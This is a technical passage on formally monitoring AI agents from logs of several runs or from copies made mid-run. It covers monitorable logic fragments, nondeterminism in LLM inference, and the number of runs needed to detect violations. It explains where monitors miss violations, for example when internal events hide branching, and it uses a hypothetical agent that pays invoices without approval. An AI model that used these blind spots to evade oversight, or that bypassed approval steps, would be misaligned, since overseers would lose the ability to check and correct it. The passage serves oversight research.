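The fragment consists of all formulas with true ⊢ φ. It contains every formula that a single run can refute in the earlier grammar, and adds disjunctions that the system can reach only through deterministic events. The last rule matters because a loop can lead back to a disjunction. The rule for a whole pile of invoices was:

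max X.([read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff) ∧ [read][ask]X ∧ [read][pay]X)

For the first invoice, only *read* comes before the "or". For the second, either *read ask read* or *read pay read* comes before it, so *read*, *ask* and *pay* must all be deterministic.

| Rule | Events that must be deterministic |
|---|---|
| [ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff | none |
| [read][ask]ff ∨ [read][pay]ff | none |
| [read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff) | *read* |
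| The either-or rule for a pile of invoices | *read*, *ask* and *pay* |

Three results describe what the monitors achieve on this fragment.

The monitor built from φ is sound, meaning that if it rejects a history that a system can produce, the system violates φ. While the flag is true, all the traces still under consideration continue from states with the same behaviour, so the proof system can combine them as evidence against one state. After the flag turns false, the traces may continue from different states, but the remaining rules need only one trace that leads to *no* and never combine several.

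The monitor is complete if all internal events are deterministic, meaning that every system that violates φ can produce a finite history that the monitor rejects. A state that violates the disjunction φ ∨ ψ violates both φ and ψ, so it can produce one history that the monitor rejects for φ and another that it rejects for ψ. The monitor rejects the union of these histories for both formulas, because adding traces never reverses a rejection.

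**Maximality.** Under the same condition on internal events, any formula that one of these monitors can check soundly and completely is equivalent to a formula in the fragment. The proof turns each monitor back into a formula, reading ⊕ as "or". Some monitors have a ⊕ after a nondeterministic event, so Achilleos and colleagues first replace each such ⊕ and its branches with *end*, and prove that the new monitor rejects exactly the same histories. For example, if *read* is nondeterministic, read.(ask.no ⊕ pay.no) becomes read.end, which corresponds to [read]tt, a formula that is true everywhere.

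A tool can therefore check from the syntax alone whether a formula belongs to the fragment. A formula that fails the check may still be equivalent to one that passes, just as some formulas with a superfluous "or" were monitorable from one run.

### Why internal events matter

Recording internal events can prevent false alarms. Suppose System B's log records which plan the agent loaded. Its traces are then *approval-plan read ask* and *settlement-plan read pay*. Once the plan is known, *read* has only one possible outcome, so it can go on the deterministic list. The rule for internal events keeps only the traces that begin with one particular plan, and neither plan has both an *ask* and a *pay*, so the either-or monitor still does not reject this history, which is the correct verdict for System B.

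An internal event can also hide a real violation. Suppose the agent's software begins every run by fetching the customer's notes, which the log records only as *fetch*. The agent then behaves like System A if the fetch succeeds and stops if it fails. This agent breaks the either-or rule because it can reach a state where asking and paying are both possible. Its traces include *fetch read ask* and *fetch read pay*. But *fetch* is not deterministic, so the flag turns false at the first step and no history leads to a rejection. Achilleos and colleagues give a system of this shape to show why completeness needs its extra condition. Soundness holds without that condition. A tool that stops monitoring a run when it meets a nondeterministic internal event would miss some violations but never raise a false alarm.

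### What remains out of reach

Single-run monitors cannot handle disjunctions, ⟨α⟩ or least fixed points. Observing several runs lets a monitor handle disjunctions, but not the other two, no matter how many runs it observes or how many events are deterministic.

The single-run arguments also apply to whole histories. For ⟨ask⟩tt, adding an *ask* arrow to an agent removes none of its traces, so any history from an agent that cannot ask could also have come from one that can.

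Rerunning an agent can't show that it violates min X.[retry]X, which forbids retrying forever. If an agent is caught in a loop, the longest trace in its history has some number k of retries. An agent that must stop after k retries could have produced the same history. More runs, or longer ones, can increase k, but the same argument still applies.

### Systems with provably deterministic events

The theorems are of little use unless some real systems have events known to be deterministic. Achilleos and colleagues show that actor systems do. An actor system consists of processes, called actors, that share no memory and communicate only by sending messages, as in the programming language Erlang. Each actor has its own address and a mailbox that holds incoming messages.

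They prove that three kinds of event are deterministic in a formal language for such systems: a message arriving from outside, a message going out, and a message between two actors whose addresses are publicly known. Each event records the message's address and content. Since an address belongs to only one actor, the event determines exactly what changed.

Two other kinds of event are not deterministic. The first is a message involving a private address, which the monitor can record only as some private communication. If two different messages are on their way to a private actor, either may arrive first, and the trace looks the same in both cases. The actor may then behave differently depending on which arrived first, for example by forwarding the value it received. The second is an event that reveals a private address to the outside, because the address could belong to either of two actors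 that behave differently.

Whether the monitor reports a violation can depend on what the log records. For example, a server receives a request, sends a start message to each of two helpers, and answers the request. One helper can then ask for more memory, and the other can close a connection. The rule forbids both actions being possible at the same point. Two runs share their first four events, then one continues with the memory request and the other with the closure. The monitor rejects this history if the helpers' addresses are public. If they are private, the log records the two start messages only as private communication, so the flag turns false and the monitor does not report the violation.

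These results are proofs about a formal language, and the work includes no measurements on running software. The proofs of determinism depend on the rules of that language, so an AI agent that samples its steps needs a separate argument for determinism.

### The smallest number of traces

A disjunction needs evidence against each of its halves, which suggests that a formula with n disjunctions needs n + 1 traces. Achilleos and colleagues turn this idea into a function, lb, that gives a lower bound from the formula's syntax:

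| Formula | lb |
|---|---|
| ff | 0 |
| tt, X | ∞ |
| [α]φ | lb(φ) |
| max X.φ | lb(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of lb(φ) and lb(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | lb(φ) + lb(ψ) + 1 |

Any history that refutes φ contains at least lb(φ) + 1 traces. For the either-or rule:

lb([read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff)) = lb([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff) = 0 + 0 + 1 = 1

The monitor thus needs at least two traces, and the derivation above shows that two are enough. If the rule also covered a third option, such as rejecting the invoice, and forbade having all three open at once, lb would be 2 and the monitor would need three traces. A conjunction takes the smaller of its two parts' values, because violating either part violates the conjunction.

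The theorem requires the halves of each disjunction to begin with different events, because otherwise one trace might refute both. For example, [read]ff ∨ [read][pay]ff has an lb of 1, but the single trace *read pay* refutes it. If a formula meets the requirement and has an lb of ∞, no history can refute it.

There is no matching upper bound. Achilleos and colleagues show this with a server that can receive a query, service it, allocate memory or close its connection. The rule is that if the server can allocate memory, then it cannot close, and the same rule holds again after it has received and serviced a query:

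max X.([allocate]ff ∨ ([close]ff ∧ [receive][service]X))

Its lb is 1, so at least two traces are necessary. How many are sufficient depends on the server:

| Where the server can first both allocate and close | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| At the start | *allocate*; *close* |
| After one query | *allocate*; *receive service allocate*; *receive service close* |
| After two queries | *allocate*; *receive service allocate*; *receive service receive service allocate*; *receive service receive service close* |

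In the second and third rows, the server can also allocate memory at every earlier stage, and the history must show this for each stage, because a server that could not allocate at the start would satisfy the rule immediately, whatever it did later. If a server can first do both after n queries, showing that it breaks the rule therefore takes n + 2 traces. The formula is the same for every n, and n has no upper limit, so no number of traces computed from the formula is enough for every faulty server.

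A monitor stops watching a run as soon as it has a new trace, so it may need extra runs to save short traces before it can save the long ones it needs. Suppose an agent working through a pile of invoices breaks the either-or rule only at the tenth. Two long traces would be enough to prove the violation, but on the first run the monitor saves *read ask* and stops. Each later run gets one invoice further, so the monitor needs at least eleven runs. Achilleos and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two traces suffice but the monitor needs three runs. They suggest, as a possible improvement, that the monitor keep recording after it saves a trace.

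Analysing the history takes comparatively little computation. According to Achilleos and colleagues, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the monitor and the length of the longest trace.

### The number of runs it takes to see them

The lower bound assumes that every run produces a useful trace, but an agent that samples its steps will mostly repeat its usual behaviour. The number of runs needed therefore depends on how likely the agent is to produce the rarest trace in the history.

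Suppose that the agent reads the invoice first in 80% of runs. After reading, it asks for approval with probability 0.99 and pays outright with probability 0.01. Suppose also that the runs are independent and that these probabilities never change. Each run then produces the two traces with these probabilities:

p = 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 for *read ask*

q = 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for *read pay*

The average number of runs until both have appeared is:

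1/p + 1/q − 1/(p + q) = 1.26 + 125 − 1.25 ≈ 125

The first two terms are the average waiting times for each trace separately. Adding them double-counts the wait for whichever trace comes first, so the last term subtracts it once.

The probability of having seen both traces within n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p − q)ⁿ

This subtracts the chance of missing *read ask* and the chance of missing *read pay*, then adds back the chance of missing both, which it has subtracted twice. After 125 runs, the probability of having seen both is only about 63%. It first reaches 95% at 373 runs. By then, almost all the remaining chance of missing either one is (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that no run has begun *read pay*.

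The cost grows in proportion as the forbidden step becomes rarer:

| Chance of paying outright after reading | Average runs to see both traces | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 125 | 373 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,250 | 3,744 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,500 | 37,446 |

Violations deep inside a run take even more runs to detect. Suppose the agent handles a pile of invoices, and the run has a 20% chance of ending before each one. The agent always asks for approval on the first nine, and on the tenth it asks with probability 0.99 and pays with probability 0.01. The probability that a run includes the payment is 0.8¹⁰ × 0.01, or about 0.0011. Even a monitor that keeps every run in full would need about 931 runs on average to collect both traces, although the lower bound for this rule is still two.

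### Properties of sets of traces

Another line of research also compares several runs, but it specifies properties of the set of traces a system can produce. Such a property is called a hyperproperty. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, give the example of a confidentiality policy under which all runs must agree on the steps at which some condition a holds, since an outsider might learn a secret from any difference. They write it in HyperLTL, which extends linear-time temporal logic with quantifiers over traces:

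∀π. ∀π′. □(a_π ↔ a_π′)

The policy requires any two traces π and π′ to agree at every step on whether a holds. If a holds at the second step of one run but not of another, those two runs violate the policy, and nothing that happens later can change that.

The policy is a k-safety hyperproperty with k = 2. A hyperproperty is k-safety if every violation shows up in at most k finite traces, and every set of traces that extends those traces also violates the property. An ordinary safety property of single traces is the case k = 1. Unlike lb, k limits how many traces a monitor could need. The server rule about allocating and closing has no such limit, because its violations can require any number of traces.

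A 2-safety rule for the invoice agent would be that no two runs may differ in whether *ask* or *pay* follows an opening *read*. Systems A and B both break it. No hyperproperty can express the either-or rule, which A breaks and B obeys, because a hyperproperty depends only on the set of traces, and A and B have the same set. Achilleos and colleagues describe sets of traces as coarser than transition systems for this reason. A set of traces records which sequences are possible but not where the system chose between them.

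The difference disappears when every event is deterministic, because a system's traces then fully fix its behaviour. Even so, Achilleos and colleagues say it is still unclear how the two kinds of logic correspond. An obvious translation, which requires each trace to satisfy the branching-time formula on its linear-time reading, fails for [ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff because no single trace can violate that formula.

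Hyperproperties have a similar problem to ⟨α⟩ when they combine "for all" with "there exists". Stucki and colleagues change the confidentiality policy to require that, for every run, there is a different run in which a holds at the same times. No finite batch of runs can refute this, because the next run might be the missing match, or confirm it, because the next run might have no match.

They prove a general result about formulas of the form ∀π. ∃π′. □F, where F compares what holds in the two traces at a single step. They count a formula as monitorable if, after any observation, some further observation would settle it for good. By this standard, the formula is unmonitorable exactly when F meets two conditions:

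- For some situation v, F(v, v) is false, so a trace in situation v cannot serve as its own partner at that step.
- For every situation v, there is some v′ for which F(v, v′) is true, so no single trace can refute the formula alone.

An example is the requirement that for every run there is another that does the opposite at every step. Any finite batch of observed runs could come from a system that can produce every possible trace, in which case every run has a partner and the formula holds. The same batch could also come from a system in which every run continues with the same situation v at the same step, for some v with F(v, v) false. Then no run has a partner, and the formula fails. Since the monitor can never rule out either case, it can never reach a verdict.

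To get around this, Stucki and colleagues give the monitor some knowledge of which traces the system can produce. They call this gray-box monitoring, whereas black-box monitoring uses observations alone. The monitor can then give a verdict if every behaviour that is possible for the system and consistent with the observations leads to the same verdict. They apply the method to data minimisation, the principle that a program should collect only the data it uses. Their monitor gathers inputs from real runs, and a static verifier analyses the program's code to settle what the runs cannot. The verdicts are sound, but the monitor may remain undecided when the analysis is too imprecise. For an AI agent, static analysis could cover the code of its tools, but knowledge of what the language model might sample would have to come from another source.

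## Whether two runs pass through the same state

The traces *read ask* and *read pay* refute the either-or rule only if the agent was in the same state after *read* in both runs. The monitor for several runs doesn't check this. It assumes the states were the same if the agent's owner has put *read* on a list of deterministic events. For an AI agent, the owner needs a reason to list *read* as deterministic.

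### Two agents with the same traces

A firm could build its invoice agent as System A or System B. In System A, the agent reads the invoice and then has two tools available, one for asking a manager and one for paying. In System B, the tool that reads the invoice contains a small language model, which labels the invoice "needs approval" or "routine" by random sampling. The software then gives the agent only the tool that fits the label. The log records the reading, labeling and tool selection as one event, *read*. This design is System B because only one next step remains after *read*.

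As before, the two agents have the same traces, so T(A) = T(B). It follows that no monitor that sees only these traces can be both sound and complete for the either-or rule:

1. Suppose that some monitor is both.
2. System A violates the rule, so by completeness the monitor rejects some finite history H ⊆ T(A).
3. Since T(A) = T(B), System B can also produce H.
4. System B satisfies the rule, so rejecting H is a false alarm, and the monitor is not sound after all.

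The proof holds for any monitor and any number of runs. Even counting how often each trace occurs would not distinguish the two agents if they ask and pay at the same rates.

Achilleos and colleagues use a slightly different example of a system that breaks the rule: a server in which only some ways of receiving a query leave both options open. The equivalent in the invoice example is a labeller that sometimes returns no label, in which case the agent gets both tools. Adding this behaviour to System B produces no new traces, but the agent then breaks the rule it previously obeyed.

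### False alarms and how to avoid them

Suppose the owner of System B wrongly lists *read* as deterministic. Once the history contains both *read ask* and *read pay*, the monitor reports that the agent can reach a state where asking and paying are both possible, although no such state exists. This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, which covers only systems whose listed events really are deterministic.

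Rerunning the agent makes this error more likely. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the false alarm comes after 125 runs on average, just as a correct alarm about System A would.

The two traces still show that the stricter rule, which forbids any such difference between runs, is broken, so a firm that objects to all inconsistency needs no other evidence. To repair the agent, a firm would also need to know whether it has System A, where the fault lies in the agent's own choice, or System B, where it lies in the labeller.

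The safe course is to leave *read* off the list. The monitor then refuses to combine traces after *read*, so it never raises the false alarm, but it also misses the real violation in System A. Other parts of a specification keep working. Achilleos and colleagues give an example in which a server must obey a rule like the either-or rule and must also do nothing after closing. For the invoice agent, the second requirement would be:

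[close]([read]ff ∧ [ask]ff ∧ [pay]ff)

A single trace *close pay* refutes this, whether or not *close* is deterministic.

### When the transcript identifies the state

There is a good argument that an AI agent's events are deterministic if the log records enough. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes what each step depends on. The model uses its weights and its context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoder then picks one token, usually by random sampling, and adds it to the context. If the weights and the decoder's settings are fixed, the context determines the probabilities of the next token.

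An agent's state includes its model, settings and environment. If a log records all of this, including every token the model reads or writes and everything in the environment that could affect a later step, then the model assigns the same probabilities to the next token in any two runs with the same log. Tool results also have the same probabilities in both runs, because the log includes whatever determines them. If the next token or tool result is the same in both, their logs still match, and the same reasoning applies to the following step. The two runs can therefore continue in exactly the same ways, so they are in the same state.

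Events can be deterministic even when the system samples them at random. Several events may be possible from a given state, as long as each leads to only one next state. System A chooses at random between *ask* and *pay*, yet all its events are deterministic. In System B, *read* is not deterministic, because the same log entry can lead to either of two states.

The argument requires leaving the random number generator out of the agent's state. Computers normally sample with a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose internal state determines every number it will produce. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script in which two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, start with the same prompt and seed and should sample the same 40 tokens. If the agent's state included the generator's state, only one next token would be possible from each state, and every agent would satisfy the either-or rule. For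 the rule to be informative, "possible" must mean possible for some random draw, and each rerun must make fresh draws to add information.

### Why traces are then enough

When every event is deterministic, a system's traces determine the answer to every branching-time question about it. The computer scientist David Park proved that two systems with only deterministic events and the same traces are bisimilar, and bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas of the modal mu-calculus. Two systems are bisimilar if some relation links their starting states and matches their steps. That is, whenever the relation links p to q and an event can take p to p′, the same event can take q to some q′ that the relation links to p′, and p can match q's steps in the same way.

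The proof links two states whenever they have the same traces. Suppose it links p to q, and p –α→ p′.

1. Since α is a trace of p, it is also a trace of q, so q –α→ q′ for some q′.
2. Let t be any trace of p′. Then α followed by t is a trace of p, and therefore of q.
3. Because α is deterministic, q can reach only q′ by α, so t must be a trace of q′.
4. By the same argument in the other direction, every trace of q′ is a trace of p′. So p′ and q′ have the same traces, and the relation links them.

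Systems A and B have the same traces but are not bisimilar, because the third step fails for them. In System B, *read* leads to two states, one with the trace *ask* and the other with the trace *pay*, but neither state has both traces.

Park's theorem concerns the complete set of traces, but a monitor has only finitely many. It therefore cannot check formulas with ⟨α⟩ or least fixed points, even with full transcripts.

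### What ordinary logs leave out

Most logs omit much of the full transcript, and many record a tool call without the details that matter later. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that queries a database for customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. A log that records only *query* makes these runs look alike, although the agent has different data in its context in each.

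Hidden reasoning causes the same problem. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a reasoning trace is a sequence of generated tokens like any other, whether or not the user can see it. If the provider returns only a summary of the trace, two runs may have identical logs even though the agent reached different conclusions before it read the invoice.

The environment can also change in ways the log doesn't record. Databases, web pages, the agent's memory and the clock may all differ between runs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the date. When their tests ran over two calendar days, this alone produced a measured divergence of up to 37.6% between outputs that would otherwise have matched. They had to fix the date before they could measure anything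 else. Hydari and Iqbal recommend testing against snapshots or recorded tool outputs. They also recommend logging the context as the software assembled it, along with any retries, validation results and guardrail decisions.

Even a complete record of the text and environment doesn't show the order in which the computer did its arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes most of the variation that users see to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's output can depend on how busy the server is.

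To measure the effect, the company asked the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It set the temperature to zero, so the decoder always took the most likely token and the answers should have been identical. There were 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

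Hardware can also change the output. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks, again always taking the most likely token, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPU types. At about 1% of token positions, the two leading tokens were nearly tied, with one at most about 10% more likely than the other, and rounding could reverse their order. When Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of additions in the layers that do most of the computing, the differences disappeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and only one problem still differed in the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, in models that reason at length, rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

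These experiments removed random sampling to isolate the effect of rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect more generally, as a shift in token probabilities, which may also matter when the decoder samples. The typical shift between GPU types in Cooper and colleagues' tests would change the odds between two tokens by about 6.5%. If a single token decided whether the agent paid outright, a 1% chance of paying might become 1.06%.

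Such a shift does not change what the agent *can* do if the decoder samples from the whole vocabulary, because every token then has some chance. But many decoders discard unlikely tokens. One method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and gives the rest a probability of zero. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates the case with 20.2%, asks a question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. With p = 0.9, the decoder keeps the first three, so the agent cannot deny the request. When the running total is very close to p, a rounding difference can decide whether the next token stays possible.

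Whether this counts as branching depends on when the deciding factor becomes fixed. Suppose that, because of rounding, the agent can only ask on one type of GPU and can only pay on another. If each run stays on one type, the choice is already settled when *read* ends, as in System B. Pooling runs from both types could then cause a false alarm, which the owner can prevent by recording the GPU type or using only one type. Server load, however, can change between tokens. If the load after *read* determines which step the agent takes, both steps were still possible when *read* ended, as in System A.

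### How many runs before two match

If the owner controls the hardware and logs full transcripts, the monitor can treat every token as an internal event. These events are all deterministic, so the theorems of Achilleos and colleagues guarantee that the either-or monitor is sound and complete, with no further assumption about *read*. However, the monitor can then combine two runs only if their transcripts are identical up to the end of *read*.

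The transcripts need not match after that point. The monitor splits in two at the "or", and each half then follows its own traces. If the agent's reasoning leads it to ask in one run and pay in the other, the two runs together prove a violation because both started from the same state.

How often two runs match depends on how varied the agent's text is. If the agent produces text x with probability P(x), two independent runs produce the same text with probability Σ P(x)². The collision entropy of the text, in bits, is −log₂ of this sum. Suppose that the agent writes 200 tokens before it finishes reading, and that each adds 0.1 bit of collision entropy. Two runs that have matched so far then have a 93% chance of matching on the next token as well. Over all 200 tokens, the chance of a match is:

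2^(−0.1 × 200) = 2^(−20) ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

Any two runs may match, so what counts is the number of pairs. Among n runs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the expected number of matching pairs is:

n(n − 1)/2 × 2^(−20)

This reaches one at about 1,450 runs. The number of runs grows quickly with the length of the text that has to match:

| Tokens written before the end of *read* | Chance that two runs match | Runs for one expected matching pair |
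|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,024 | 46 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.05 million | 1,450 |
| 400 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1.5 million |

A matching pair is useful only if the agent asks in one run and pays without asking in the other. If the agent pays without asking 1% of the time, about 2% of matching pairs are useful (2 × 0.99 × 0.01). The owner would need about 50 matching pairs to expect one useful pair, and getting that many takes roughly 10,300 runs. If the monitor could assume that *read* was deterministic, it could compare every run with every other, and would need only about 100 runs on average.

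The 0.1-bit figure is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured how many next tokens are plausible on average as a model writes. Near the start of the output, models with alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions, had as few as 1.2 plausible next tokens, or about 0.26 bits of ordinary (Shannon) entropy per token. Collision entropy cannot be higher than Shannon entropy, but it can be much lower. If the two were equal, the 200-token case would take about 117 million runs. The number of plausible tokens usually fell as the models went on writing, so later tokens may add fewer bits than the first ones.

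### Fine and coarse events

An owner can get more matches between runs by recording less detail. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, including scheduling meetings and searching email. The tools always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tools' inputs had an average overlap of 0.69, and the order of the tools had an average similarity of 0.87. Most of the models used only about two different sequences of tools in ten runs of a task, so a few runs are enough to give matching pairs if the owner records only the sequence. But 60% of the first differences between runs came in the first two steps, so matches are harder to find for rules about later steps.

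Yagubyan also found that variation in the order of the tools predicted whether the agent completed its task correctly, but variation in their inputs did not. Many of the differences in input were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that separate executions need not be identical if they agree on the properties that matter to the process. Neither point shows that coarse events are deterministic, because two runs may both complete the task even though the agent had different options along the way. System B could handle every invoice acceptably while its labeller hid the choice.

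Coarse events therefore risk false alarms, and fine events risk missing violations because matching runs are so rare. The best level of detail depends on the rule. For the either-or rule, readings can safely be treated as equivalent if they leave open the same choices between asking and paying, even if the states differ in every other way. An owner who knows the software can sometimes tell which details affect those choices. In System B, the label determines which tool the agent gets, so the log must include it. A greeting that the agent wrote before reading doesn't affect the tools, so the log can probably omit it. But even the greeting could matter if the decoder discards unlikely tokens, because the model computes token probabilities from a context that includes the greeting.

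Lowering the temperature also produces more matches, as the 1,000 answers about Feynman show, but it changes the agent being tested. An outright payment that happens once in a hundred runs at the normal temperature may never happen at temperature zero.

A better option is to have the model write less before the choice. If the software puts the invoice into the prompt before the model writes anything, every run reaches the choice with the same context, and no matching is necessary. This works for the first invoice but not for the tenth, because the agent has written a great deal by then. To get two continuations from the same state at that point, the owner would have to copy the agent mid-run.

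## Copying the agent in the middle of a run

Fresh runs of an agent rarely reach the same state once the agent has written a few hundred tokens. Forking a run avoids waiting for two runs to match by copying the agent and its environment partway through and continuing each copy separately. If the copies are exact, all the continuations start from the same state.

### Tests that copy a system

Theorists have used copying since the 1980s to define when two systems behave alike. They fix a set of tests and call two systems equivalent if no test in the set distinguishes them. Abramsky's *Observation Equivalence as a Testing Equivalence* (1987) gives tests that characterise observation equivalence, a version of bisimilarity that ignores silent steps. These tests can try an event, copy the system at any point and test each copy separately, or go through all possible runs of another test.

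*The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) describes tests of processes as button-pushing experiments on machines. A reactive machine waits for the observer to press the button for an event, then performs the event or refuses it. A generative machine chooses its own events while the observer watches. An observer who can also copy the machine in its current state can watch several ways the run might continue from there. An AI agent is closer to a generative machine, because a monitor can watch for a payment but cannot trigger one.

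When the copying happens matters. Consider two tests of the invoice agent:

1. Copy the agent at the start. The test passes if one copy begins *read ask* and the other begins *read pay*.
2. Let the agent read the invoice, then copy it. The test passes if one copy asks next and the other pays next.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy at the start | can pass | can pass |
| Copy after *read* | can pass | never passes |

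Copying the agent at the start gives the same evidence as two fresh runs, so it cannot distinguish two systems with the same traces. Copying it after *read* distinguishes them because System B has chosen by then.

*Equivalences on Observable Processes* (Ulidowski, 1992) gives a pair of systems that are even harder to tell apart. In the invoice example, they would be two agents that each read the invoice, open the ledger, and then ask or pay. The early decider settles on asking or paying as it reads, while the late decider sometimes leaves both outcomes possible until it opens the ledger. In any run of either agent, the only possible event after reading is opening the ledger, and after that only one of asking and paying is possible, so even a monitor that could see exactly which events were possible at each step could not tell the agents apart. Copying the agent between reading and opening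 the ledger can distinguish them, because only the late decider can then ask in one copy and pay in another.

Ulidowski calls copying a local test, because it uses only what happened in finitely many copies. A global test combines the results of all possible runs. For example, ∀t passes if every possible run of the test t passes. Robin Milner imagined that the weather determines a machine's choices, so an observer who controlled the weather could see every possible run by trying every kind of weather. This works only if the weather has finitely many states. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou instead gave each transition a probability, so that an observer could become confident of having seen them all by repeating the experiment. Ulidowski agrees with earlier critics that global tests make unobservable behaviour observable and that nobody can implement them.

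For an AI agent, the random draws correspond to the weather, and a monitor can't try all of them over a long text. But it doesn't have to try them all to refute the either-or rule, [read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff). One copy that asks and another that pays are enough, whatever other continuations the monitor has missed. The objection does apply when the monitor has to show that something *never* happens.

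Ulidowski also argues that cleverer local tests, which try several events at once or combine the results of many copies by a more elaborate rule, would distinguish no more systems than attempts, refusals and copies already do. The theorem covers rules that combine individual results only at the end and never treat a better result as a worse one.

### Evidence in the shape of a tree

Forks turn a run into a tree. Its root is the agent's starting state, each branch carries an event, and the tree splits wherever the monitor made a copy. The following rules say when a finite tree refutes a formula:

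| Formula | When a tree refutes it |
|---|---|
| tt | never |
| ff | always; the root alone is enough |
| [α]φ | when an α-branch from the root leads to a subtree that refutes φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | when the tree refutes φ or refutes ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | when the tree refutes φ and refutes ψ |
| max X.φ | when the tree refutes φ with the whole loop put in place of X |

Achilleos and colleagues needed a flag to block the rule for "or" after a nondeterministic event, because their traces might have come from different states. Here both halves of the evidence are attached to the same node, which stands for one state, so the rules are sound without a list of deterministic events. The either-or rule for a pile of invoices no longer needs *read*, *ask* or *pay* to be deterministic.

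Every violation of a formula built from these operators also has a finite tree. The proof builds the tree one operator at a time:

1. A state that violates [α]φ has an α-arrow to a state that violates φ. Put α in front of that state's tree.
2. A state that violates φ ∧ ψ violates one of the two, and the tree for that one serves.
3. A state that violates φ ∨ ψ violates both. Join the two trees at their roots, which is the step that requires a copy.
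4. For max X.φ, let S be the set of states that have no finite tree refuting the loop. Suppose a state in S violated φ with X standing for S. The first three steps would give a finite tree for this violation, in which some branches might end at states outside S. Each of those states has a finite refuting tree of its own. Attaching these trees would produce a finite tree refuting the whole loop, which contradicts the choice of S. Every state in S therefore meets φ with X standing for S, so the greatest fixed point contains S. Any state that violates the loop lies outside S and has a finite tree.

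The same argument covers loops inside loops. As with fresh runs, a given set of copies may still miss the evidence.

A tree can also replace multiple runs that repeat the same beginning. The server described earlier breaks its rule because it can allocate memory at every stage and can also close after n queries. Showing this violation takes n + 2 traces. With forks, one run can handle the n queries and then close, while n + 1 copies, one made at each stage, show that the server could have allocated memory there.

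### What copies still cannot refute

Copying does not help with ⟨α⟩, for the same reason fresh runs do not. An agent given an extra option can still produce every tree it could before, so no finite tree refutes [read]⟨ask⟩tt. A thousand copies that never ask may be persuasive evidence that asking was impossible, but they do not prove it.

An observer can test whether a reactive machine can take an action by pressing the button for it, because the press fails if the action is unavailable. The owner of an AI agent can run a similar test on part of the state. On a copy, the owner's software can call the approval tool directly, and an error would prove that the agent could not have used the tool successfully. If the tool works, the owner still does not know whether the model could have chosen it.

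A monitor also cannot use copies to refute least fixed points such as min X.[retry]X, which bans retrying forever. An agent that stops at the end of each branch could produce the same finite tree as one caught in a loop.

### How many copies it takes

Suppose that the agent has read an invoice and now pays without asking with probability 0.01. If each copy makes fresh random draws, the chance that at least one of n copies does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This first reaches 95% at 299 copies, by which point another copy has almost certainly asked. Reaching the same confidence with fresh runs takes 373 runs, and works only if the owner already knows that *read* is deterministic. When the monitor had to find matching 200-token transcripts, the expected number of useful pairs reached one only after about 10,300 runs.

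| Chance of paying outright from the copied state | Copies for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Copying saves more runs when the fault is deep inside a run. In the earlier example, the run had a 20% chance of ending before each invoice, and the agent could pay outright only on the tenth. Fresh runs would need about 2,789 attempts for a 95% chance of showing both choices, even if the monitor could assume that the states matched. With copying, the monitor needs about nine runs on average to reach the tenth invoice, and then 299 copies. An owner who doesn't know where the fault is has to copy the agent at every invoice, which takes 2,990 copies for a run of ten. Each copy only has to continue until the agent asks or pays.

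The monitor must copy the agent as soon as *read* ends, before the agent starts to decide, so that each copy reasons afresh. If the agent has already reasoned for a page and concluded that the invoice needs approval, almost all the copies will ask for it.

One fork point may also be the wrong one. Suppose the labeller in System B returns no label for one reading in twenty, which leaves the agent with both tools, and the agent then pays outright 1% of the time. Copying any other reading reveals nothing. The owner can trade readings against copies:

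| Copies per reading | Readings for a 95% chance | Copies in total |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 62 | 18,538 |
| 2 | 3,025 | 6,050 |

Many copies per reading make sense when it is expensive to reach the reading, and few when it is cheap.

### How engineers copy agents today

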